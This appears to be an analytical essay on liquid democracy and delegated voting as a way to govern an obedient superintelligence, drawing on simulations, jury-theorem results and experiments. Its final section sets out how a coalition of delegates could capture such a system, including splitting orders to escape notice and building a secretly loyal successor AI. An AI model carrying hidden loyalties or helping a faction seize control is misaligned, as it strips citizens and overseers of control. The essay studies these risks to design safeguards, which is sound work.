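In this design, each voter writes a ranked list of delegates and a ballot of their own, encrypts both, and posts them on a public ledger. The voter's software splits the key into shares and sends them to the members of a committee. A set number of members can rebuild the key together, but a smaller group learns nothing. At the count, the members publish their shares, and anyone can then open the submissions, trace the delegations and check the total. Voters can replace their submissions until the deadline, and only the latest version counts.

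Nobody has used such a system on a large scale, so Li and Pournaras simulated delegations with data from real voters. In the Swiss town of Aarau, 1,700 residents had voted on how to spend part of the town's budget, and 222 of them had also answered detailed surveys. The researchers scored those 222 on their confidence in political matters and their local contacts. The bottom half (111 people) became the delegators, and the top tenth (about 22) became the possible delegates. In the simulation, delegators were more likely to choose someone from their own district and someone close to them in age and political position.

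When delegations are visible, popularity matters as well. Each delegator's liking for a delegate is multiplied by (1 + *d*)^*h*, where *d* is the number of delegations the delegate already has and *h* is the herding strength, which plays the same role as *γ*. Suppose a delegator finds X and Y equally suitable, but X already has nine delegations and Y has four. Their popularity ratio is 10 to 5, and X's chance of being chosen is 50 per cent at *h* = 0, 67 per cent at *h* = 1, 74 per cent at *h* = 1.5 and 89 per cent at *h* = 3.

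The middle column of the next table gives the leading delegate's share of first-choice delegations. The last column converts it into a share of all 222 votes, assuming that all 111 delegators' first choices stand and everyone else votes directly.

| Delegations | Leader's share of first choices | Leader's share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed (*h* = 0) | 14% | about 7% |
| Visible, *h* = 1.5 | 64% | about 32% |
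| Visible, *h* = 3 | 94% | about 47% |

Sealing doesn't make delegates equal. With 22 delegates, an even split would give each less than 5 per cent, but the leader gets 14 per cent simply by resembling more of the delegators. Strong herding multiplies that share by more than four. Even then the leader falls short of a majority, partly because the model has half of the people vote for themselves. Anyone who looked only at the Gini coefficient for all voters could easily miss this new super-voter. At *h* = 1.5 the coefficient is only 0.48, compared with 0.44 without herding, because half of the people have given their votes away in both cases.

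How much sealing would help in practice depends on *h*, which no one has measured for delegations. Li and Pournaras looked at comparable exponents from other networks. In a study of 47 online social networks, the exponents ran from about 0 to 1.5, and in 70 per cent of the networks, new links increased less than in proportion to popularity. Citation networks had an exponent of about 0.95. The figure of 64 per cent is therefore at the top of the plausible range, and 94 per cent is outside it. Li and Pournaras use 0.3 as their default, which means mild herding. DAOs record the time of each delegation, so researchers could estimate *h* from those records, although token holders may copy one another more or less than citizens would.

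Visible delegations also make the result depend on who acts first. The researchers ran the Aarau election 40 times with the voters in random order. At *h* = 3, the set of winning projects varied between runs almost three times as much as it did under sealing. Under strong herding, most delegations went to whoever took an early lead. An organised group could exploit this by delegating to its candidate in the first few minutes and letting strangers follow. If early delegations are hidden, the group gains only its own members' votes.

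### Chains among 150 voters

Delegates in the Aarau model can't pass on the votes they receive, which limits concentration. Li and Pournaras therefore built a more abstract model of 150 voters in which delegates can. When delegations were visible, nearly all the chains of delegation led to one delegate, whose share of the votes approached 100 per cent over 15 runs. When delegations were sealed, the largest share was about 24 per cent.

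The paper also reports the effective number of delegates, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. If four delegates each hold a quarter of the votes, the sum is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 and the effective number is 4. In the model, this number was about 1 with visible delegations and about 10 with sealed ones.

Even with an effective number of about 10 delegates, six people out of 150 could decide a simple majority vote. This would happen if one delegate had 24 per cent of the votes and 14 others had about 5.4 per cent each, because the leader and five of the others would together have 51 per cent. Sealing replaces a single ruler with a small committee, which is a real improvement if its members compete with each other but helps very little if they are friends.

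Li and Pournaras do not state how strong the herding is in this model, although they compare the result with networks in which the effect of popularity is far more than proportional. The contrast is probably sharper than it would be with weaker herding. An electorate of 150 is also too small to show how either number would change with millions of voters.

### Backup delegates and fallback ballots

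A delegate who holds many votes can do damage by failing to vote, and both parts of Li and Pournaras's ballot guard against this. If the delegate at the top of a voter's list doesn't vote, the vote goes to the next one who does. If none votes, the voter's own vote counts. The program also uses the list to break delegation loops, by moving one member of the loop to their next choice.

Ranked lists are older than this design, and the Bavarian Pirates used them from 2012. *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (2021) finds that they raise participation, because fewer votes get lost in loops or end with people who abstain. The results also depend on the rule for following the lists. Suppose P ranks Q first and R second. Q doesn't vote but has delegated to S, and both R and S vote. One rule follows Q's delegation and gives P's vote to S, whom P may not know. Another gives it to R, whom P chose.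 In *Incentivising Participation in Liquid Democracy with Breadth-First Delegation*, Kotsialou and Riley (2018) recommend the second rule, which favors people closely connected to the delegator. They show that under the first rule, which is the standard one, receiving a delegation can leave a person worse off, which would discourage people from being delegates.

To test the safeguards, Li and Pournaras removed the 30 per cent of delegates with the most delegated votes, as an attacker might by taking them offline. This lost up to 26 per cent of the votes when each voter had only one delegate, but about 3 per cent when voters could rank up to three delegates and add a fallback ballot. The missing delegates' own votes can account for almost all of that 3 per cent, since 30 per cent of the 22 delegates is six or seven people, or about 3 per cent of the 222 voters. The improvement also appeared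 in data from twenty other budget votes in Warsaw, Amsterdam and Budapest.

A loss of 26 per cent could easily change a result. If one side had 60 per cent of the votes and its leading delegates went offline, it could be left with 34 per cent against the other side's 40. Anyone trying to take over a superintelligence by popular vote might find it easier to silence a few opposing delegates than to win over their supporters. With fallback ballots, an attacker would gain very little by doing this.

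The safeguards don't help when a delegate with many votes turns up and votes against the delegators' wishes. Under a ranked list, a popular first choice also keeps all their delegated votes as long as they vote, whereas Gölz and colleagues' program would move some of those votes to others. A fallback ballot requires citizens to form an opinion on the question, which delegation was supposed to spare them. Citizens with a hundred orders a day to consider would more likely leave a standing instruction, such as to vote no on every order. That might be a sensible precaution, but it could also block an urgent repair if many delegates failed to vote at the same time.

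### What sealing hides from the public

Secrecy during the vote makes bribery harder. A buyer who pays for a delegation before the count can't be sure of getting it, because the voter can submit the agreed delegation, show proof of it, and later replace it. Li and Pournaras acknowledge that buyers have ways around this. A buyer can insist that the voter submit only once, or watch the ledger until the deadline. A buyer can also wait for the count, when every delegation becomes public under the voter's pseudonym, and pay only the voters who kept their promise.

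The committee would be another target. If it had ten members and any six could rebuild the keys, six corrupt members could read every delegation in advance, and they alone would know which delegates were worth bribing. Five members could prevent the count by refusing to publish their shares. These attacks may not be worth the trouble for a town budget, but control of a superintelligence would be worth an enormous effort to an attacker.

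The larger drawback is that honest citizens can't see a super-voter emerging. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2026) argues that organisations need to measure the distribution of power while a decision is under way, and proposes a measure that covers everyone in a delegation chain as well as the people who finally vote. Li and Pournaras's system seals delegations until the count, so nobody can take that measurement earlier. Public outcry led Binance to withdraw the Uniswap tokens it had registered, and forum members tracked DFINITY's share by watching for jumps in the totals. If delegations had been sealed, Binance's critics and the forum members would have had to wait until the decision was made.

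Sealing also weakens recall and override. Delegators can still withdraw their votes before the deadline, but they don't know how many votes their delegate now carries or how that delegate has voted. If such a vote gave the winners lasting command of a superintelligence, citizens would learn who had captured it when everything was published afterwards, but that wouldn't help them get it back.

A compromise would combine the two designs. Delegations could stay sealed while people chose their delegates, then become public for a few days before voting began. During those days, delegators could take back their votes but not reassign them. This would restore some public scrutiny without letting the leading delegates attract more votes. Neither study tests this combination, and it would add days to every decision.

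It would also be hard to keep delegates' popularity secret from one vote to the next. Li and Pournaras point out that the delegations published after one round reveal which delegates people rely on most in the next. A town that votes once a year might forget who was popular last time, but citizens who voted on orders every day would see yesterday's most popular delegates before they chose today's. Herding could then return even if each day's delegations stayed sealed until the count.

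## When concentrated delegation makes group decisions worse

Herding can make a group's decisions worse even if the delegate everyone chooses is honest and well informed. If a thousand people delegate to one person, the group replaces a thousand separate judgments with one, and no other votes remain to outweigh that person's mistakes.

Researchers usually study this loss with yes-or-no questions that have a right answer, such as whether a bridge will bear a certain load. They assign each voter a competence, the probability that the voter answers correctly, and compare how often the group is right with and without delegation.

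### The jury theorem and the star

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that a majority vote becomes almost certain to find the right answer as the electorate grows, if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time.

If three voters are each independently right two thirds of the time, all three are right in 8 cases out of 27 and exactly two are right in another 12, so the majority is right in 20 out of 27, or 74 per cent. With 11 such voters the figure is 88 per cent, and with 101 it is above 99.9. On average, about 67 of the 101 are right, and the number rarely differs from that by more than 10. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right.

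*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026), a paper on jury theorems, cites a 1989 proof that a large electorate is almost certainly right if its voters' average competence is above one half, even if some voters are less competent than others. In *Liquid Democracy in Practice*, Revel, Halpern and colleagues point out that a large electorate is almost certainly wrong if the average is below one half.

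Independence between voters' judgments is harder to do without. Voters who rely on the same news report can all be wrong together, however many they are. If every citizen asked a superintelligence for advice before voting on what orders to give it, millions of votes might reflect little more than one judgment.

Delegation also reduces the number of independent judgments. *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?* (Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how this can hurt a group's decisions with a star-shaped network. The person at the centre is right four fifths of the time. Everyone else is right two thirds of the time and knows only the person at the centre. Each of them could reasonably decide that this person is the better judge and delegate to them.

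| People in the star | Group is right if all vote | Group is right if all delegate to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 83% | 80% |
| 11 | 90% | 80% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% |

Delegation makes no difference in a group of three, but it does harm in a group of five, and in a large group it lowers the chance of a correct decision by almost 20 percentage points, even though it raises the average competence behind each vote from about 67 to 80 per cent. When 101 people vote separately, their mistakes mostly cancel out, but when one person casts all 101 votes, every vote is wrong whenever that person is, which happens one time in five.

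The centre can do this damage without holding all the votes. Suppose the other voters are right two thirds of the time. If the centre holds a quarter of the votes and is wrong, the right answer gets only about half of the total (¾ × ⅔ = ½). If it holds any more than a quarter, its mistakes usually decide the result. If the other voters are right only 52 per cent of the time, about 4 per cent of the votes is enough. A super-voter is therefore most dangerous on hard questions, where most people do little better than chance and also have most reason to delegate.

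### Why local delegation rules can do harm

In 2018 Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia asked whether a better rule for delegating could avoid such losses. Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, summarise their result. The "gain" of a rule is the probability that the group is right with delegation minus the probability that it is right when everyone votes. Kahng and his co-authors wanted a rule to meet two conditions:

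- Positive gain: in at least some situations, delegation makes the group more likely to be right.
- Do no harm: for any loss one cares to name, however small, delegation costs no more than that in any sufficiently large electorate.

"Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective" proves that no local delegation rule can guarantee that a group is always at least as likely to decide correctly as it would be under direct voting, and sometimes more likely. A rule is local if each voter's decision to delegate depends only on the people that voter knows. The proof holds even if people delegate only to those more competent than they are.

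Suppose a group consists of a thousand separate pairs of friends, and in each pair one friend is right 40 per cent of the time and the other 55 per cent. If all 2,000 people vote, the majority is right only about 1 per cent of the time, because average competence is below one half. If the weaker friend in each pair delegates to the stronger, the majority is right more than 99 per cent of the time. To capture this gain, a rule has to let people delegate when they know one better-informed person. But everyone at the edge of the star also knows one better-informed person, so under the same rule they all delegate to the centre. They could avoid this mistake only if they knew how many others were delegating to the same person.

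Delegators on the Internet Computer are in much the same position, because they have no official record of how many votes a delegate carries. Even a full record would help only those who looked at it and understood that a delegate's popularity made them a worse choice.

Kahng and his co-authors also found a rule that meets both conditions, but it isn't local. It limits how many delegations anyone may receive, directly or through chains, to a number that grows more slowly than the square root of log *n*, where *n* is the number of voters. For ten million voters, that square root is only about 4. The condition restricts how fast the limit grows and doesn't set an exact number, but it leaves hardly any room for super-voters. Halpern and colleagues object that such a rule needs a central planner who monitors and controls everyone's delegations. A cap of this kind could also serve as a political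 safeguard, which would be judged on more than accuracy.

In 2019, Ioannis Caragiannis and Evi Micha showed that a local rule can do much worse than both direct voting and a dictatorship. For example, suppose that 10,000 people are each right 52 per cent of the time, and that they all know one person who is right 60 per cent of the time. A direct vote is almost certain to be right, and letting an expert whom nobody knows decide alone would be right 90 per cent of the time. If the 10,000 delegate to the person they know, the group is right only 60 per cent of the time.

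Caragiannis and Micha also observed that delegating to a less competent person can help. Suppose an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time casts all nine votes in a small group. If the expert instead casts three votes, and two other members who are each right 75 per cent of the time cast three each, the group is right 86 per cent of the time. Telling people to choose the best delegate they know is therefore not always good advice. Even a planner who knows everyone's competence would have difficulty finding the best arrangement, because approximating it is computationally hard.

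*A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) replies that such cases matter little in practice, because in a realistic electorate they would be small parts of a much larger network, and the jury theorem would ensure a correct result overall. But this assumes a minimum number of final delegates and a limit on their weight. Neither the Pirate Party nor the main blockchain organisations had such a limit, so the reply is an argument for adopting one.

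### Choosing delegates independently

Halpern and colleagues offer a stronger defence. They ask what usually happens when people choose delegates with some randomness and at least a mild tendency to favour competence, whereas Kahng and his co-authors had looked for a rule that never fails on any network, however unusual.

Their main result is that delegation does no harm in a large electorate if it is very likely both that the largest delegate's share of all votes shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows and that delegation raises the average competence behind the votes by at least some fixed amount. The largest delegate can therefore have many votes, as long as they are a small part of the total.

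If nobody casts more than *w* of the *n* votes, the standard deviation of the number of correct votes is at most √(*nw*)/2. Suppose a million votes end up with delegates who are right 53 per cent of the time. On average, the right answer gets 530,000 votes, which is 30,000 more than half. If each delegate has 100 votes, the standard deviation is about 5,000, so the right answer is almost certain to win. If each has 10,000, the standard deviation is about 50,000, and the right answer wins only about seven times in ten.

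Halpern and colleagues prove that three kinds of behaviour meet their conditions:

| Behaviour | Who delegates | Whom they choose | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | A fixed share of people | Anyone more competent, at random | Grows more slowly than the electorate |
| Confidence-based | Less competent people more often | Anyone, at random | At most in proportion to log *n* |
| General continuous | A fixed share of people | Anyone, with competent people more likely | At most in proportion to log *n* |

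Confidence-based delegation works even if people have no skill in choosing delegates. The least competent delegate more often, so the people who do vote are more competent than average. Weights stay small because delegation chains are usually short. If half of the people delegate at random, each person has on average half a direct delegator, a quarter of a delegator one step further away, and so on, which adds up to one extra vote.

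In the upward model, votes accumulate much faster. The process is the same as in Gölz and colleagues' model with one randomly chosen delegate, except that people are ordered by competence instead of time of arrival. Gölz and colleagues worried about how many votes a super-voter would have, while Halpern and colleagues only need the super-voter's share of all votes to shrink.

This reassurance depends heavily on how many people still vote. In the earlier illustration, when ten million citizens delegated 98 per cent of their votes, one person held about 73 per cent of the total. Delegation still becomes harmless as the number of citizens grows, but by the same formula that share would not fall to a quarter until there were about 10³⁰ citizens.

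The model also leaves out herding. In it, people may favour competent delegates, but each chooses regardless of whom others have chosen. Real delegators can often see which delegates are popular, and the Internet Computer's default of following DFINITY came close to the star. When nearly everyone follows DFINITY, the network's decision is only as good as DFINITY's. The largest delegate's share would not shrink if more people joined and kept the default.

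Halpern and colleagues conclude that decentralised delegation is "inherently self-regulatory". Their proofs support this for people who choose independently, but the deployments suggest that independence needs some protection. Keeping delegations secret until the count might protect it.

### Which networks are safe

Halpern and colleagues assume that anyone can delegate to anyone, whereas Chatterjee and colleagues study networks in which people delegate only to those they know. Under their basic rule, voters who know more than a set number of better-informed people delegate to one of them at random, and everyone else votes directly. Rules like this do no harm and can improve decisions if everybody knows everybody, if everyone has the same number of randomly assigned acquaintances, or if there is a limit on how many people anyone knows.

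These networks have no hub like the centre of the star. In the star, the rule would make people vote, because they know only one better-informed person. But if the set number were five, six celebrities known to everybody would be enough to concentrate the votes again. In the simulations in *Power in Liquid Democracy*, power was likewise more evenly spread when people had fewer connections. A nationwide vote would probably have many such celebrities, since people can delegate to politicians or television scientists they have never met.

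Chatterjee and colleagues also give two conditions under which delegation does no harm on any network. The first limits each delegate's weight, extending Halpern and colleagues' result beyond networks where everyone knows everyone. The second requires that very few people delegate (slightly fewer than the square root of the number of voters) and that nobody is almost certain to be right or wrong. Chance alone shifts a direct vote by about that square root, so a smaller block of delegated votes rarely changes the outcome.

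That limit is far too strict for the deployments. About 3,600 members were registered in the Pirate Party's early years. The square root of that is 60, but 673 of them delegated. For a million voters, the square root is 1,000, so fewer than one in a thousand could delegate.

All these results assume that the final voters make independent mistakes. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) applies the same conditions to votes that aren't independent. It also analyzes gain separately for each value of a signal, because a rule could help when a widely read report is right and do harm when the report is wrong, and an average could hide that harm.

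### Experiments on how people delegate

In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (2022, last revised June 2026), Mooers, Campbell and colleagues prove that some delegation to known experts can always improve on a vote by everyone. The result holds for any finite electorate with at least two non-experts, if the non-experts' chances of being right range from 50% up to the experts' level. The improvement requires most non-experts to keep voting, even though they know that the experts are more likely to be right. Experiments can test whether people delegate this sparingly.

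In the laboratory version, 300 participants, mostly students, guessed which of two boxes contained a prize. Each received a message naming a box and learned how likely the message was to be right. Experts' messages were right 70 per cent of the time and non-experts' messages between 50 and 70 per cent. Non-experts could vote or delegate, and the computer assigned each delegated vote to an expert at random.

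| | Groups of 5 | Groups of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 | 3 |
| Share of non-experts who should delegate | 22% | 16% |
| Group is right if everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Group is right with the best use of delegation | 73.1% | 84.3% |

Participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as they should have. Delegation did worse than simple majority voting in three of four comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Even perfect use of delegation would have gained little more than one percentage point, and both methods gave the same result in over 70 per cent of cases.

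To study the cases where the methods disagreed, Mooers and colleagues simulated the experiment 100,000 times by resampling their data. Majority voting was right more often in these cases in about 70 per cent of the simulations for groups of five and 67 per cent for groups of 15. The paper's introduction describes this as majority voting being right in over two thirds of disagreements, but the detailed results are more modest, with a most likely split of 54 per cent to 46 for groups of five.

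A second experiment tested people who didn't know how accurate anyone was. The 550 online participants watched 300 moving dots for one second, then said whether the few that moved together were going left or right. The 20 per cent of participants with the best recent records served as experts. Participants judged their own accuracy well but overrated the experts. In the largest groups, of 125 people, they thought the experts were right 70 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 59 per cent and the average for everyone was 56 per cent.

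Such a small advantage can't make up for the lost votes. If 125 independent voters are each right 56 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 91 per cent of the time. If 25 experts who are each right 59 per cent of the time share all the votes equally, their majority is right about 82 per cent of the time. In the simulations based on this experiment, majority voting beat delegation on the disagreements 87 per cent of the time for groups of five, 97 per cent for groups of 15 and 95 per cent for groups of 125.

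Mooers and colleagues think participants compared themselves with an expert and forgot that others were doing the same, which is also the mistake people make in the star. Participants in the laboratory learned after each round how many others had delegated, but hardly changed their behaviour. Other participants, who could abstain instead of delegating, abstained far less often than the first group delegated, and in the laboratory their groups did at least as well as under majority voting. Abstention leaves the decision to all remaining voters with equal weight, so it doesn't create a super-voter.

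The experiments may understate what delegation can achieve, because the experts were only slightly better than everyone else. In a group of five where one expert is right 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 to 70 per cent, the best use of delegation improves accuracy by 14 per cent. But the computer identified the experts correctly and spread the delegated votes among them, which real delegators may not do.

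In March and April 2022, Revel and colleagues ran six experiments in which people had to find experts for themselves. The 101 participants came from 14 countries and took part in groups of 11 to 32 people with some social ties. They faced 25 questions in five subjects, such as recognising landmarks, matching music to films and predicting sports results. For each subject, they could vote or name a delegate from their group. They later answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare the group's decision with what a direct vote would have produced.

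*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) reports six experiments with 168 participants and more than 11,000 votes. Less competent participants delegated more often, and their delegates were on average more competent than they were. The paper concludes that liquid democracy was more likely than direct voting to find the right answer. Mooers and colleagues reply that this advantage isn't statistically significant.

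The two sets of experiments are compatible. People seem fairly good at finding someone who knows more than they do, but poor at judging how many others should delegate too. Groups of up to 32 acquaintances answering a survey are also weak evidence about herding among millions, where popularity is visible and most people know delegates only by reputation.

### When voters want different things

Revel and colleagues limit their claims to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a dam will hold. This limit matters for a superintelligence that obeys a vote, because some votes may be about whose wishes it should serve, such as whether the dam's water should go to farms or to a city. The jury theorem assumes that everyone wants the same outcome and that those who vote the wrong way are mistaken, but a farmer who votes for the farms isn't making a mistake that city dwellers' votes should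 correct.

Suppose that 60 of 100 citizens want the water for the farms and 40 want it for the city. If 25 of the 60 delegate to a hydrologist who privately favours the city, the city wins by 65 votes to 35. The hydrologist may be right about every fact and still defeat what most people want. A larger electorate doesn't help, because a million citizens in the same proportions would still give the city 65% of the vote. "Do no harm" gives no protection here, since there is no correct answer to measure harm against.

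Mooers and colleagues briefly consider voters with different aims. In their example of one expert and two non-experts, delegation helps people who share the expert's aims, while those who don't would prefer a system with abstention, in which they keep some influence. Before anyone knows who agrees with whom, the two systems are equally good on average. Delegators in a real vote would need to judge a delegate's aims as well as their knowledge, and someone planning to capture the superintelligence would have a strong reason to hide their aims.

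Many orders to a superintelligence would depend on both facts and aims. Whether a reactor is safe enough depends on the chance of an accident and on how much risk its neighbours should bear. Citizens might delegate to an engineer because the engineer understands accidents, and find that the engineer has also decided how much risk the neighbours must accept. Separate votes on the facts and the aims would let citizens delegate their vote on one and cast their own on the other, but whoever drafted the questions would have much power over what counted as a fact.

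## How a few delegates could capture a superintelligence

An engineer who holds many delegated votes and misjudges a reactor makes one bad decision, and citizens can choose another delegate before the next vote. Delegates who wanted lasting command of an obedient superintelligence would try to make the next vote worthless. The argument that they could succeed has five steps:

1. Votes gather on a small number of delegates.
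2. Some of these delegates combine into a decisive coalition.
3. The coalition passes an order, and the system carries it out before delegators can react.
4. The order changes the voting rules or disables the opposition.
5. Delegators take back their votes, but the votes no longer command anything.

Each step depends on the one before it, so a safeguard that reliably stopped any one of them would prevent capture. The deployments provide good evidence for the first step and patchy evidence for the next three. They provide none for the last, because no delegated vote has controlled a system able to keep a group in power against everyone else.

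### Proposals to govern AI by delegated vote

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for commanding an advanced AI system by delegated vote. The closest is Hall's plan for chatbots, in VentureBeat's *How to keep humans in charge of AI*. Users would vote on a company's central guardrails, the limits on content that apply to every version of its model, such as rules on slurs or satirical images of real people. The votes would bind the company, though a written constitution would set out which proposals it could veto. Users would hold voting tokens that also pay for computing time, and Hall would encourage them to delegate these to "validated experts" who explain their votes in public. He notes that no tech platform had yet tried such a system.

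If a few experts gained control of those votes, they would decide what a chatbot may write or draw. That could matter a good deal for public debate, but users could switch to another chatbot, and the experts couldn't use the guardrails to stop anyone from voting.

Other plans have only some of the features that the capture argument assumes. In Hall's account, the experiments AI companies have run consulted randomly chosen assemblies. *A Liquid Democracy System for Human-Computer Societies* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2022) uses "liquid democracy" to describe a reputation system in which members rate one another, and simulates it for an online marketplace. *Designing Democratic Governance for Post-AGI Society*, a forum post, would put advanced AI under local assemblies that federate upwards. Despite its title, *Building Political Superintelligence* is about tools that help citizens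 and institutions understand trade-offs and contest power. In one informal sketch, democratic countries would use daily delegated votes to decide how fast AI may advance and which uses to allow, but those votes would regulate AI rather than give it orders. The capture argument therefore can't be tested against a real design, and a careful designer might include safeguards that the argument leaves out.

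### How votes could gather on a few delegates

Super-voters emerged in the Pirate Party and in DAOs without anyone planning to capture a superintelligence. A group that wanted to capture one would also campaign for delegations, and it could use AI to do so. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems changed people's political attitudes more than elite debaters did, and were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. They did not test whether AI can win delegations, and the advantage over debaters disappeared when the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as a person.

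People might also delegate to AI systems. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, warns that a single capable agent could accumulate transitive delegations from many users. Citizens would have a good reason to choose an AI agent, since it could study all of a day's hundred orders, unlike a human delegate. But if millions of people chose copies of the same agent, the company that trained it could influence all their votes at once. Citizens might also delegate to the superintelligence itself, which would then help choose its own orders.

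### An invented electorate

An example with invented numbers illustrates how few delegates a majority might require. Of 1,000,000 citizens, 100,000 vote directly, including 1,000 who are delegates. Another 600,000 delegate their votes and 300,000 do neither, so 700,000 votes are counted.

The 1,000 delegates receive delegated votes in proportion to 1/rank. The second most popular delegate gets half as many as the first, the third gets a third as many as the first, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/1,000 is about 7.485, the first delegate receives 600,000 ÷ 7.485, or about 80,000 votes. The tenth receives about 8,000 and the last about 80.

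A simple majority is 350,001 votes, and the top 44 delegates together hold slightly more than that. The next table shows how the number of delegates needed for a majority changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Delegates in the decisive coalition |
|---|---|
| As described | 44 |
| Every delegate receives the same number of votes | 583 |
| Half of the direct voters stay away | 32 |
| There are 10,000 delegates, with votes still in proportion to 1/rank | about 170 |
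| An order needs two thirds of the votes cast | about 190 |
| An order needs a majority of all citizens | about 290 |

These votes are somewhat less concentrated than in some of the deployments. The top five delegates cast 26 per cent of all votes here, compared with about a third on the Pirate Party's federal platform in 2010. The top ten have 39 per cent of the delegated votes, while Gitcoin's top ten held nearly 48 per cent of delegates' voting power. Nobody knows how delegations would spread among a million people with one vote each, and both comparisons are weak evidence because the Pirate group was small and Gitcoin's votes depend on tokens.

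The figure of 44 also holds only if the leading delegates are willing to work together, and many of them would probably lead opposing camps. If only every second delegate on the list joined, starting with the first, all 500 of them together would have about 328,000 votes, which is still short of a majority. Political rivalry could therefore be a strong protection, as long as the rivals stay independent.

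But a coalition can win with votes from people who know nothing about it. If the order looks attractive and the 99,000 direct voters who aren't delegates split evenly, 24 delegates are enough. Some of the 24 might also support the order in good faith, because they believe what the others told them about it.

Outsiders could also assemble a coalition. *Controlling Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (2024) argues that delegation creates opportunities for bribery and control that don't exist when everyone votes directly. Someone who wanted to bribe a majority of individual voters in this electorate would have to approach about 350,000 people, and could hardly keep that secret. Bribing or threatening 44 delegates would be far easier, and command of a superintelligence might justify devoting large resources to it.

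Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study of how a few people could use AI to take power. Coups this small succeed because other people don't resist, whether from fear, confusion or a belief that the plotters have wide support. A coalition of delegates would have a similar advantage, since it already has its delegators' votes and only needs the delegators to do nothing. However, the study covers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, so applying it to delegates is an inference.

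### The race between recall and execution

Suppose that the 60 heaviest delegates combine to give themselves a safe margin. They have about 375,000 votes, and everyone else has about 325,000. About 25,000 of the coalition's delegators, or one in 15, could defeat the order by withdrawing and voting the other way, since each would take one vote from the coalition and give one to its opponents. If they withdrew but didn't vote, it would take about 50,000. Opponents could also look for 50,000 new votes among the 300,000 citizens who normally take no part.

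Getting one in 15 delegators to switch is harder than it sounds, because they must notice the order, object to it and act before the deadline. If 30 per cent notice in time, half of those object and half of the objectors act, about 28,000 people switch and the order fails. If only 25 per cent notice, about 23,000 switch and the order passes. Most of these people delegated because they didn't want to follow every vote, and few of ENS's token holders seem ever to have changed their first delegate.

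How long delegators have to withdraw their votes depends on the voting rules. If the system counts recalls until voting closes, they have the whole voting period. If it fixes each delegate's weight when voting opens, as Compound does, recalls after that don't affect the vote. On the Internet Computer, a proposal takes effect as soon as more than half of all voting power supports it. The 60 delegates couldn't end a vote early under that rule, because they have only 375,000 of a million votes. But if the rules removed inactive citizens from the total, as the Internet Computer now does with inactive neurons, the total would fall to 700,000 and the delegates could pass their order within minutes.

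Once the order passes, the race depends on how fast the system works. Davidson and colleagues calculate that an AI system thinking 100 times as fast as a person and working around the clock would do 300 days of human thinking in one day. Building robots or taking over a power station would still take time, but changing the voting software might take seconds. *Designing Democratic Governance for Post-AGI Society* lists the mismatch between human and AI speed among its unsolved problems, and notes that people might respond too slowly even if they could see everything the system did.

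A compulsory delay would help delegators more than faster recall would. In *Liquid Democracy: Governance After Red vs. Blue*, Jim Rutt argues for liquid democracy in the United States but worries about votes taken in a panic, such as a vote on civil liberties in the week after 11 September 2001. For major laws, he proposes a confirming vote 30 or 60 days after the first. Over 60 days, opponents of the coalition would need to persuade about 420 of its delegators a day.

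The coalition could also use the 60 days. If it recruited the next ten delegates on the list, its opponents would have to persuade about 37,000 delegators instead of 25,000. It could also claim that an emergency made waiting impossible. The system would need emergency procedures, because some orders, such as one to contain an epidemic, would be useless two months later. Someone would have to decide which orders could skip the delay, and a coalition would have a strong reason to seek control of that decision.

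### What a single order could do

A coalition gains lasting control only if its victory affects later votes. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024) distinguishes five parts of a decision process that a democratic body might control: informing decisions, specifying the options, making the decision, starting the process, and metagovernance, which means setting the rules of the process. If the same majority controls both ordinary orders and metagovernance, a coalition that wins once can change the rules for every later vote. DFINITY had this power when it used the votes of its default followers to help end the default.

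An order that openly abolished recall would alarm people. A coalition could instead order the system to protect the vote from fraud and to stop voters from changing delegates while it investigates. The coalition could also split the plan into several orders, beginning with a stricter identity check and later suspending the votes of anyone who fails it. Davidson and colleagues warn that an AI system may not recognise some misuse within a single session, because each request looks legitimate and the pattern appears only across many. Voters who considered each order separately would have the same difficulty.

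A coalition might capture the superintelligence without changing the voting rules. Davidson and colleagues describe AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve an institution but work for someone else, and which could give the same loyalty to systems they help build. A coalition could order the superintelligence to design its successor and leave the details to a committee of coalition members. If the committee made the successor secretly loyal to the coalition, citizens could still vote and recall delegates, and the successor could carry out nearly all their orders to avoid suspicion. Davidson and colleagues think it would be very difficult to give a prominent system such a loyalty unnoticed today, but expect it to become easier as AI systems take over AI development.

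People could then recall their votes, but this would not restore their command of the superintelligence. In an ordinary state, citizens could still resist, because rulers need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could replace all of these people, so that a mutiny or a general strike would have little effect. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* goes further and argues that whoever controls a superintelligence can defeat any opposition, including an army or a legislature that demands the superintelligence back.

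Several readers of that essay disagreed. One pointed out that there may be many superintelligences, and another that they might police each other. Such policing could work if they answered to different people, but if they all obeyed the same popular vote, they would all receive the coalition's order and carry it out.

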